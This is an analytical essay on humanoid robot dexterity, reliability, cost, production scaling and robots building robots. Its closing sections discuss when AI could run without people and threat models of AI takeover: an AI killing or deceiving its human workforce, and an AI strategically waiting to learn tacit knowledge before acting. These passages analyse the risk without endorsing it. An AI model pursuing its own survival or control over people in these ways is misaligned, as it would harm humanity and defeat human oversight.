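The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, thinks today's humanoids are missing a sense of touch. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and describes an experiment by the physiologist Roland Johansson in which a person picks up and lights a match. With numbed fingertips, the same person fumbles and takes several times as long, although their eyesight and muscles are unchanged. If Brooks is right, collecting more of the usual training recordings, which leave out touch,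 won't produce skilled hands. Engineers will first have to build better sensors and learn what to record with them.

The opposing view is that existing robot hands can do far more than their software allows. The roboticist who designed the household challenges chose several because he expected them to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots then inserted a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone. He said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what simple grippers and vision could do, and that more demonstrations seemed to be enough.

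Teleoperation gives this side another argument. If an operator recording demonstrations can spread peanut butter with a robot's two-fingered gripper, the gripper must be good enough for that task, and the robot lacks only the control to do it. But this argument covers only tasks that operators can manage, which are naturally the ones companies record. It also doesn't show that operators can do those tasks as quickly or reliably with the gripper as with their bare hands.

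Robots without touch seem able to learn some delicate tasks, so Brooks's position looks better as a claim about how reliably they can do them. The vision-only robots failed almost half of their attempts at the household challenges, while Vulcan, which is among the few robots to handle varied objects commercially, has sensors that measure force. Companies that bet on software are also adding touch sensors. International Business Times Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026) reports that Figure AI's latest humanoid has fingertip sensors that respond to a force of three grams. But the Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99 per cent reliability, a job that is usually very hard for robots. A vision-only robot that could open unfamiliar locks 99 times in 100 would be strong evidence against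 Brooks.

Smarter general-purpose AI does not automatically make a robot better at handling objects. Anthropic tested language models as supervisors of a vision-language-action model, which controls the robot's movements. The pair did worse than the robot model on its own, because the supervisor interfered with movements that would have worked. The best recent supervisors close most of this gap, and the strongest ones help, mainly with tasks that the robot model can't do alone.

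### Reliability, batteries and cost

A success rate of 99 per cent can be poor for a factory, even though it sounds excellent for a household robot. A production line that is meant to run day and night but is available only 99 per cent of the time stands still for more than three and a half days a year. At 99.99 per cent, it stands still for about 53 minutes. The problem grows when machines depend on each other. If ten machines in a row are each available 99 per cent of the time and stop independently, the whole line runs only about 90 per cent of the time. If each is available 99.99 per cent of the time, the line runs about 99.9 per cent of the time.

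Small failure rates add up even when a robot repeats a single task. In an 11-month trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure AI's humanoids loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. A robot that kept up this pace around the clock and succeeded 99 per cent of the time would mishandle about 17 parts a day. If it succeeded 99.99 per cent of the time, it would mishandle about one part every six days. At the lower success rate, somebody has to stay close by, and their pay would offset much of the wages the robot was supposed to save.

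Batteries also limit a robot's working day. International Business Times Australia says Boston Dynamics' Atlas and 1X's Neo both last four hours on a charge. To cover 24 hours, such a robot would need six full batteries, plus time to swap or charge them. The best four-legged robots last about two hours, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough ground.

Robot prices vary widely. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells its G1 humanoid for $13,500. A Neo costs $20,000, or about $500 a month to rent, and Rivière and Denain put Figure AI's humanoid at $130,000 and Stretch at $300,000 to $500,000. The purchase price doesn't include repairs, so renting might appeal to customers partly because the supplier could handle them. Software can sometimes keep a damaged robot working, though it can't replace broken parts. Skild AI has shown a robot model that adapts to a jammed motor or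 a missing limb.

### How many robots are working

Sources disagree on how many humanoid robots exist. For 2025, International Business Times Australia gives 13,317 shipped, while the research firm Counterpoint counted 16,000 installed, according to Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026). The figures for the first half of 2026 are further apart. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipped worldwide, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry report claims more than 40,000 from China alone. The counts may use different definitions of a humanoid or a shipment. The sources do agree that China dominates the market.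 Its share is more than 97% in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) and almost the same in the industry report.

Shipment figures don't measure how much work robots do. The Chinese report says the industry has moved on to routine use at scale, but it cites the shipment figure itself as evidence, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) gives the same figure and says leading manufacturers are putting robots to work on trial factory lines. Smart Analytics Global found that industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70 per cent of shipments, but An ninh Thủ đô adds that relatively few robots are doing work of economic value. Counterpoint lists research and data collection among the main uses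 in 2025. A humanoid that a person steers all day to record training data counts as installed, even though it doesn't replace a worker.

Most robots that do useful work look nothing like people. Amazon alone has deployed more than a million robots in its warehouses, most of them with little autonomy. By comparison, Figure AI's humanoids worked 1,250 hours at BMW in one of the best-known trials so far, or about 31 forty-hour weeks for one employee.

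## How fast robots could be built, and build each other

Robot bodies can't be copied like software, so a program that could do most manual jobs would have very few robots to control if it arrived tomorrow. Ordinary factories run by people could probably be making millions of humanoids a year within about three years of such a breakthrough. Output might grow much faster if robots could build robot factories, but nobody has yet made robots that can.

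### What ordinary factories could produce

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots a year the world could be making by the end of 2030. In their scenario, robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and buyers suddenly want as many as they can get. They assumed ordinary manufacturing, in which human engineers, managers and workers run the factories with no help from the new robots.

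| Robot type | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time of output | Possible yearly output at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million most likely |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No separate estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, from historical comparisons alone |
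| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide to future growth because output started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing rather than work. Denain and Rivière therefore assumed that the doubling time would lengthen to about nine months by the end of 2027, when factories would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year.

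One estimate of how much a sudden rise in demand can speed up production comes from wars. American output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War changed demand, and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. For tanks, yearly growth went from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold in the United States and from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold in the Soviet Union. In these cases, the war multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The war in Ukraine had a smaller effect on world production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera. Their growth factor rose from 1.11 to 1.32.

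If robot production sped up by 1.4 to 2.2 times, the world would be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. This estimate may be too high, because a wartime government can order car plants to make tanks. It could also be too low, because a machine that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to its buyers than any product in the comparison.

Denain and Rivière then looked at what a robot factory needs, which gave them the lower figures in the table. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, and they think a robot plant in China could take six to nine. Elsewhere, a new plant usually takes two years or more, though a company can refit an existing American car plant in six to ten months. Much of 2028 would therefore be spent building factories, leaving only about two years of production at full speed.

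Denain and Rivière based their estimate of the floor space on RoboFab, a small humanoid factory owned by the American company Agility. It covers 70,000 square feet and is meant to make 10,000 robots a year, though it currently makes 150 to 500. They assumed that it would reach 60 per cent of its target. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They think 40,000 to 120,000 people could run these plants. RoboFab plans to employ 500, and at the same ratio of workers to robots the plants would need nearly 800,000, so the estimate holds only if large factories need far fewer people per robot.

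The scarcest parts are precision reducers, sets of gears that turn the fast, weak spin of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, including six of a type that suits heavy joints such as the thighs. The world makes about three million of that type a year, so even if all of them went into humanoids, factories could build only 500,000 robots a year. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful by comparison, and existing supplies of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million humanoids.

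Reducers are easier to make than computer chips, because they need no clean room and their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres. Denain and Rivière think that strong demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Better hands would use up this supply faster. Each hand of Tesla's Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators, the motors and similar parts that move its joints. If most makers chose hands like these, the number of reducers in each robot could triple or more.

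### How cheap robots could become

The price of a robot should fall as output rises. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that a humanoid costs $100,000 while factories make about 10,000 a year, and that its cost falls by 20 per cent each time output doubles, as happened with solar energy. After *n* doublings, the cost in dollars is

$$C_n = 100{,}000 \times 0.8^{\,n}$$

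Ten doublings raise output about a thousandfold, to roughly ten million a year, and bring the cost down to about $10,700. That output is the top of the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible for 2030. The final cost depends heavily on the 20 per cent fall with each doubling. Todd cites estimates from 5 to 40 per cent for other industries, which would give costs of about $59,900 and $600 respectively after ten doublings.

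A $10,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Todd allows a third of the price each year for maintenance, which doubles the hourly cost, and about three cents an hour for electricity. At first, the computing to run the robot's AI might cost as much as $10 an hour. Todd expects this to become negligible within six years, because each year AI programs need only about a third as much computing as the year before to get the same result. The robot would then cost less than a dollar an hour.

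Todd thinks that at this price the world might want a billion robots a year, and that converted car plants could supply them, perhaps within five years. He estimates the supply by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing about 1,500 kilograms. If half of that capacity went into 80-kilogram robots, it would produce about 840 million a year.

Denain and Rivière's floor-space figures suggest this estimate is about ten times too high. A square foot of car plant produces about 0.1 cars a year, and they expect a square foot of humanoid plant to produce about 0.09 robots. A humanoid is lighter than a car, but it has dozens of precise joints and may need as much room on the assembly line. Converting every car plant in the world would then yield about 80 million robots a year. Todd himself says growth would probably take much longer without the car plants. If output doubled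 every year, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years.

### From human workers to robot factories

Neither estimate includes robots that build robots. Denain and Rivière leave them out because they would matter only after ordinary factories had produced many capable machines. Todd guesses that very advanced AI could make the growth 2 to 10 times as fast as anything in the past.

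If robot factories could build more and better robot factories, physical growth would keep accelerating. Davidson and Hadshar call this process an industrial explosion and divide it into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note.

1. **AI-directed human labour.** AI systems do the planning and management, while people still do the physical work. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system can watch and advise each of them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that workers would become about twice as productive and organisations about three times, and that twice as many people would do manual work after AI had taken over office jobs. Together these would raise output about tenfold, but only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.
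2. **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines replace the human workers. No single robot copies itself. Instead, a group of factories makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the group as a whole can build another like it. Many of the robots would be humanoid at first, but other shapes would be more efficient later.
3. **Very small machines.** Bacteria multiply faster than large animals, partly because a small object has more surface for its weight and can take in material faster. Davidson and Hadshar expect designers to move to smaller and smaller machines for the same reason. This stage is the most speculative, since it relies on the example of living cells and on theoretical designs.

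### How long one doubling would take

During the second stage, the speed depends on the robot doubling time, which is how long the world's stock of robots and similar machines takes to double. The most recent doubling took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long a doubling would take with today's machinery if AI systems could do all the thinking and control robots as well as people control their bodies.

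They first compare what factories are worth with what they produce. In 2022, American manufacturers used buildings and equipment worth $5.4 trillion. They added $2.6 trillion of value, meaning the value of their output minus the materials and services they bought. If all of that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in

$$\frac{5.4\ \text{trillion dollars}}{2.6\ \text{trillion dollars a year}} \approx 2.1\ \text{years}$$

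Davidson and Hadshar's note inverts this ratio and the next one, and has "billions" where it should have "trillions", but its answers follow from the correct figures.

Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time. The calculation also ignores human labour, which makes up roughly half the cost of new equipment. Davidson and Hadshar think that cheaper robot labour and factories running day and night would more than make up for this. They also expect much better management by AI to make the doubling two to four times as fast, which brings the estimate to a year or less. The economic data alone give two years, so the shorter estimate depends mostly on a guess about how much better AI would run a factory.

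Their other calculation asks how soon a robot would earn the price of another robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would do three times as much, and Davidson and Hadshar double this again because the AI would direct it as well as the most productive people work. It would then earn $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for its own replacement in

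$$\frac{100{,}000\ \text{dollars}}{240{,}000\ \text{dollars a year}} \approx 0.42\ \text{years, or 5 months}$$

Davidson and Hadshar consider this estimate too short, because the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory. If a plant's owner spreads its cost over ten years of production, the price of each year's robots includes a tenth of it. If the number of plants has to double every year, the price of each year's robots has to cover a whole new plant, so this part of the price rises tenfold. Plants would also have to be built in weeks instead of one to two years. Allowing for both problems raises the estimate to one to two years. They then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of today's price.

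Both methods give about a year, the figure in the main text. But the appendix with the calculations ends with "a few years", partly because past demand for products such as solar panels and electric cars doubled their numbers about every two years. One to a few years fits this evidence better than a single year.

Others have reached similar results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example in which automated factories could double in two years if they made only more factories. If a quarter of the factories made other goods, the total would grow 1.75-fold every two years and double in about two and a half. Damon Binder, a physicist by training, used government tables that record what each industry buys from the others, so his estimate covers mines and power stations as well as factories. He found that an economy with free labour could double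 roughly every year, according to an interview with him published by Forethought, the research organisation behind Davidson and Hadshar's note.

These estimates are not independent. Binder was one of two people who suggested the factory calculation to Davidson and Hadshar, and Moorhouse interviewed him. All the estimates also assume that machines can already do every physical job in the supply chain, from mining to wiring a substation, and the robots of 2026 are very far from this.

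### How growth could speed up

The doubling time would probably shorten as robots became cheaper to build. If engineers halve the cost of a robot, the same effort builds twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar found that costs halved after about three doublings of production in the economy as a whole, 1 to 2.5 in hardware industries and up to 10 in some chemical and energy industries. They conclude that the growth rate would probably double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. Todd's assumption that robots get 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling is close to the middle of this range, since costs would then halve after slightly more than three doublings.

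Suppose that the number of robots has to grow about a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings. If each takes a year, the whole process takes ten years. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and the last takes six weeks:

$$3 \times 1 + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} \approx 5.4\ \text{years}$$

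If the growth rate doubled after every doubling in the number of robots, the thousandfold growth would take only two years. If the rate doubled after every five doublings, it would take seven and a half. If the growth in the 5.4-year example continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so some physical limit would have to slow the growth before then.

Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how fast growth could become. A population of fruit flies can double in days under ideal conditions, which shows that complicated moving things with brains, legs and wings can multiply that fast. Unlike robots, though, fruit flies don't need industry such as steelworks to reproduce. The final limit would come from sunlight. Five per cent of the solar energy that reaches the earth would be enough to power 100 trillion robots using 100 watts each, about as much as a human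 body uses.

They also extended the cost trends up to this limit, which gave a final doubling time of a few hours under the middle assumption and less than a second under the fastest. No factory could build anything in less than a second, so the trends must break down before then, but the calculation doesn't show where.

### When a robot population would level off

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, treat humanoid robots, which they call androids, as a population with births and deaths. For robots that help to build other robots, their equation is

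$$\frac{da}{dt} = a\left(r\,e^{Ka} - \delta\right)$$

Here *a* is the number of working humanoids in billions, *r* is how many new robots each existing one adds per year while the population is small, and δ is the fraction that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The number *K* describes how each robot's contribution changes as the population grows. It is negative if robots get in each other's way, for example by competing for materials, and positive if each robot becomes more productive.

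The population grows when the robots build more robots than they lose, that is, when *r*e^(*Ka*) is greater than δ. Zaccone and colleagues describe four regimes.

1. **Robots from human industry.** People and conventional machines make nearly all the robots. Production stops if the people stop. This is the present situation.
2. **Robots as helpers.** There are enough robots to make a difference in factories, transport and repair, but human-run industry still contributes more to production.
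3. **A self-sustaining population that levels off.** Robots build more than enough to replace their losses at first, but *K* is negative, so each one contributes less as their number grows. Growth stops when new robots only just replace old ones.
4. **Self-amplifying growth.** *K* is zero or positive, and robots build more than they lose. Nothing in the equation stops the growth, so it continues until something outside the equation does, such as a shortage of energy.

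In the third regime, the population levels off at

$$a^* = \frac{\ln(r/\delta)}{|K|}$$

Suppose each robot helps build one new robot every five years, so *r* is 0.2, and robots last ten years on average, so δ is 0.1. If *K* is −0.1, each extra billion robots lowers every robot's contribution by about 10 per cent. The population then levels off at about 6.9 billion, when each robot adds 0.1 new robots a year, just enough to replace those that wear out.

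Zaccone and colleagues also calculated how many humanoid robots there would be if robots did not build other robots. They started from about 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and Morgan Stanley's projection of a billion in 2050. If that trend continued, there would be about four billion in 2100, compared with about ten billion people. To match the human population by 2050, the number of humanoids would have to grow by 73.5 per cent a year for 25 years. Zaccone and colleagues present this as an extreme test rather than a forecast, and they point out that outnumbering people would not by itself give robots power over them.

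Robots building robots would have to add only about 3 per cent a year after losses, on top of continued human-run production, for humanoids to catch up with people by 2100 in this model. A constant doubling time of one year means continuous growth of 69 per cent a year, and would turn a million robots into ten billion in just over 13 years. So if Davidson and Hadshar are even roughly right about the second stage, robots could outnumber people within decades of reaching it. The model can't show when that might happen, because a single number, *r*, stands for mining, chip production, assembly and everything else that goes into a robot, and nobody has the data to measure it.

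### What could hold growth back

Weak demand is the most immediate obstacle. Todd expects the first general-purpose robots to work badly, which would limit sales. Todd also thinks some buyers may insist on robots that are safer than people, as regulators do with driverless cars. A public backlash could keep robots out of many jobs. In the war industries that Denain and Rivière studied, output dropped sharply as soon as demand ended.

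Building many robots could also weaken demand for more of them. Davidson and Hadshar's five-month payback assumes that a robot earns money at today's wages, but a large supply of robots would push down pay for manual work. If pay fell to a quarter of today's level, a $100,000 robot would take 20 months to earn back its price. If the robot's price also fell to $10,700, it would take about two months. Rapid growth therefore requires robot costs to fall faster than the value of the work, and owners to keep putting the proceeds into more robots.

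Electricity would not be much of a constraint at first. According to Todd, an Optimus uses about 0.3 kilowatts, so ten million of them running constantly would use about 26 terawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency, cited by Zaccone and colleagues, expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. A billion robots would use about 2,600 terawatt-hours a year, nearly three times as much as those data centres, not counting the electricity needed to build the robots or to run AI for them in data centres.

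The electricians and line workers who would build the extra power supply are already scarce. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the shortage is holding back the construction of data centres and the power systems they need. Robots could in principle do this work, but they still struggle to connect cables inside a PC. Until they improve a great deal, growth in robot production will compete with data centres for the same tradespeople.

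Permits for factories, mines and power lines can take years. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country that waived them could grow fast enough to soon have most of the world's industry, and that other countries would follow for fear of falling behind economically and militarily. This is a good reason to doubt that every country would hold back for long. But a country that waives its own permits still needs ore, chips and machine tools from abroad, and its suppliers may have slower permitting or refuse to sell.

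Minerals for the first waves of robots are not a serious problem. Ten million humanoids would weigh about 800,000 tonnes, less than 1 per cent of the weight of the cars the world makes each year. Much greater growth could run into shortages. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that supplying a hundred times today's energy with solar panels would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper. Known deposits and estimated undiscovered ones total only about 6.6 billion tonnes. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that ordinary rock contains vastly more copper at low concentrations, and that engineers would find ways to use less copper.

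Davidson and Hadshar add that shortages of raw materials have never stopped the world economy from growing, because people found substitutes and better ways to mine. But the world economy has never doubled every year. Substitutes and new mines that arrive within ten years are soon enough for an economy that grows by a few per cent a year, but if the economy doubled every year, demand would be about a thousand times higher after ten years. So scarce minerals are more likely to slow the growth than to stop it.

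Wear could also slow the growth of the robot stock. If the stock doubled every year with no breakdowns, it would grow at a continuous rate of 0.69 a year. If robots last three years on average, as Todd estimates, about 0.33 of the stock is lost each year, which cuts the growth rate to 0.36 and raises the doubling time to 1.9 years. If they last ten years, the doubling time is only 1.2 years. Zaccone and colleagues likewise found that robots' average working life affected whether humanoids could catch up with people by 2100 much more than the number of humanoids in 2025 did.

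## When AI could keep running without people

Ten million robots would not make AI independent if people still had to repair the power stations. If an AI system killed its human workforce, or lost it to a plague, its data centres would soon lose power as fuel stopped arriving or transformers failed, and nobody would replace its chips as they wore out. Similarly, Čapek's robots win their war but then face extinction because they can't make more of themselves.

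AI's dependence on people protects us better against extinction than against losing power. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argued in January 2026 that AI systems would have to be able to manage without people before they killed everyone, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us". But she finds it plausible that they could take over the world and keep firm control while people still did key physical jobs. AI systems could also trick or force people into building the industry the systems lacked.

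### What self-sufficient AI would need

Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for the point at which this dependence ends. It means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She proposed it as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", a term so vague that people argue about whether it already exists.

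If people vanished, the most urgent job would be keeping the power on. Robots would have to fuel power stations, inspect and repair the stations and power lines, and maintain the buildings that house the chips. At first, AIs could increase their numbers without new hardware by making their code more efficient or training smaller models to do the work of larger ones, so that more copies fit on the same chips.

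Once those savings ran out, it would need new chips. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into thin discs of silicon called wafers, and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns using light. They would also have to build the data centres for the new chips and the power stations to supply them. Robots and lithography machines have their own suppliers, and robots would have to do that work too.

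"Indefinitely" makes this a very strict test. The AI systems would eventually have to find new materials and sources of energy as the old ones ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids. Cotra thinks this would take science and technology far beyond today's. An AI population that only had to survive for a few years could do without most of this, because it could run on existing chips, which last for years.

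The definition also depends on what machines are already doing. Suppose an AI system could run every power station in the world, but people still ran them all. If those people died, the system might not get robots to the stations before the grid failed, so it would not count as self-sufficient. Cotra acknowledges that it might improvise, though.

She expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to delay automation within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once AI can do the work. The industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, she argues, and AI companies could buy or replace slow suppliers. That is believable for chip design, but less so for mines and power lines, whose permits alone can take years.

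### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

People might not notice when AI became self-sufficient. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody knows whether the machines could keep running without them. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes three thresholds that a sector of the economy could cross on the way to self-sufficiency. Each depends on what would happen to the sector's output if all the people were removed.

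If people stopped working today, output in every major sector would fall to zero. Farming has far more machinery than it had a thousand years ago, but if nobody could do farm work, the tractors would stand idle and people would starve, as they would have then. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce any output without people. It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output.

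Imagine a country's copper mines at four points in time. The figures are invented and give yearly output in thousands of tonnes.

| Stage | People and AI together | Without people | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Adequacy | 120 | 3 | 90 |
| Parity | 200 | 95 | 90 |
| Supremacy | 400 | 410 | 90 |

At adequacy, losing the people would still be a disaster, since output would fall by 97.5 per cent. At parity, people would still be better at many of the tasks, so output would fall by more than half if they left. The mines would lose 105,000 tonnes without people and 110,000 without AI. At supremacy, people would only get in the way. Chess has already reached this stage, as a person paired with a chess computer weakens it unless they accept every move it suggests.

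The two losses in any one row don't have to add up to 100 per cent, because people and machines make each other more productive. The definitions also mean that parity can't come before adequacy, because as long as all output would be lost without the people, no more than that can be lost without the AI.

### From AI research to AI production

Cotra expects two sectors, AI research and AI production, to set the pace for all the others. AI production covers chips, the factories and equipment that make them, power stations, and everything else needed to build and run AI systems.

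In her view, AI research was already close to adequacy in 2026. She thought that if AI agents had to replace every researcher, they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years, and no company would hand over its research just to find out. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity a couple of years later. At parity there would in effect be millions of researchers working on AI instead of thousands, which she thought would bring supremacy within another year.

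According to Planned Obsolescence, the AI systems produced by this rapid research could probably learn new skills, including mining, electrical work and controlling robots, from a tiny fraction of the data that today's systems need. Automating AI production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. If production reached supremacy, involving people would hinder any physical goal, from digging up ore to fighting a war. Every country would rely entirely on automated armed forces, and Cotra thinks AI systems could then easily take over if they tried.

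*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a forecast from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, includes two of Cotra's median dates, by which she thought a milestone was as likely as not to have happened. They were early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. The forecast's own dates for similar milestones are early 2031 and late 2034, though its second milestone also covers everything needed to win wars. It also defines parity slightly differently, by comparing the effect of losing all the people with the effect of going back to the AI of 2020.

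Cotra put the chance of self-sufficient AI arriving in 2026 at 2.5 per cent. She imagined that AI systems better than the top human experts in every field might appear during the year and quickly work out how to run industry with the roughly 10,000 humanoids then in production, or with other machines they could adapt. She gave a 0.5 per cent chance to an uncontrolled AI population that even the American military could not destroy or bring back under control. The second figure can be lower because AI that could survive without people might still obey them.

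### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagreed about when AI would become self-sufficient. Cotra thought it would more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, put the chance of it happening within 20 years at under 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

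Cotra's dates don't fit together perfectly. Her median date for parity in AI production was mid-2032. At that point AI could keep producing chips and power without people, so it would already be self-sufficient or close to it. But in the debate she gave self-sufficient AI a 50 per cent chance within ten years. Both forecasts are rough guesses, and a difference of a few years is small next to her disagreement with Lee.

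Lee and Cotra disagree first about whether bodies or software hold robots back. Lee blames the bodies, especially the hands. Cotra thinks software is more likely to be the obstacle, as she believes it was for driverless cars. If she is right, better software would make thousands of existing robots useful at once. Lee weakens his own argument by suggesting that very cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

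Repair costs are the more important part of Lee's case. He contrasts a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two and breaks after a few days with a human body that can work for decades. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week, the robot will never pay for itself, even if its price keeps falling. A cut finger heals by itself, and nobody knows how to manufacture a hand that does. Lee compares this with flight. Aircraft outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

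As a reporter, Lee went to see Starship's delivery robots at George Mason University six years before the debate. They were simple boxes on wheels that carried lunches at four miles an hour, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of repairs, human labour and thin profits. Self-driving software from Google's sister company Waymo handled 99 per cent of situations correctly about ten years ago, and people found it very hard to predict how long the remaining 1 per cent would take.

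The Starship example is weaker than the Waymo one because delivering lunch earns very little. A robot that helped make scarce AI chips could be worth a lot to its owner, so investors would have much more reason to fix its faults. Waymo had plenty of money and a valuable product, and it still took years to fix the last few errors.

Lee expects that going from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots will take 10 to 20 years. Denain and Rivière calculate that a sudden rise in demand could make the output of established robot types double every 10 to 16 months. If humanoid output doubled every year from 16,000 in 2025, the total built, including any that had worn out, would pass ten million in 2034 and 100 million in 2037. Cotra's ten years would therefore be long enough if AI needs ten million humanoids, but slightly too short if it needs 100 million.

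#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough to run a chip factory. Much of what skilled workers know is tacit knowledge, which they have never put into words. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. They would have to relearn what thousands of people in Taiwan now know, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. AI systems that had killed those people would face the same problem, and their existing chips would probably wear out before they solved it.

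Cotra has two answers. Companies could train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still at work, because automating their jobs would be profitable. Or AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The first answer depends on how much companies would gain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the United States has too few people trained to run new chip factories. Cotra added that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, was not expanding fast enough for the demand she expected. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but doubted that robots would help much. He assumed that machines already do most routine work in these factories and that people fix them when something unusual happens. If so, companies would have to automate the hardest part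 of the work.

Lee's thought experiment is a better argument against an early, sudden takeover than against self-sufficient AI in general. In Cotra's forecast, people first spend years working beside the machines, and AI systems could learn from them throughout. An AI system that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to wait until it had learned what people know.

Trial and error takes time, though. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an earlier debate with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that AI would often have to learn to handle rare situations by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can improve. Some mistakes are also harder to recover from than others. A chip factory can throw away spoiled wafers while an AI system learns, but if the system makes a bad mistake at the power station that supplies its own data centre, it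 may not get a second try.

#### The last one per cent of each job

Lee expects companies to mostly use specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and pay a person to do the rest. For example, a robot arm bolted to the floor is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid, and someone can bring it a box of parts. Companies would then expand by adding both machines and people. If machines took over 99 per cent of the work in an industry and its output grew a hundredfold, the industry would need as many people as before.

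The remaining work would also be scattered. Someone has to climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under floors to connect them. If a factory needs a material from a mine in Chile where machines can do every task but one, someone has to be at the mine to do that task.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this leftover work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because they trained on very broad material. She thinks physical work will follow the same pattern, with machines becoming able to do many awkward jobs at around the same time. Robot models do benefit from mixed training data, which gives her view some support, but they probably still fail far too often to work in a mine or a substation.

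#### Routes without humanoid robots

Self-sufficient AI might not need humanoids. Cotra can imagine highly intelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratories until they create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January post, she suggested that such machines might resemble bacteria, reproduce within hours and use common elements such as carbon and oxygen. That would make most of the supply chain unnecessary, including the chip factories and the tacit knowledge needed to run them.

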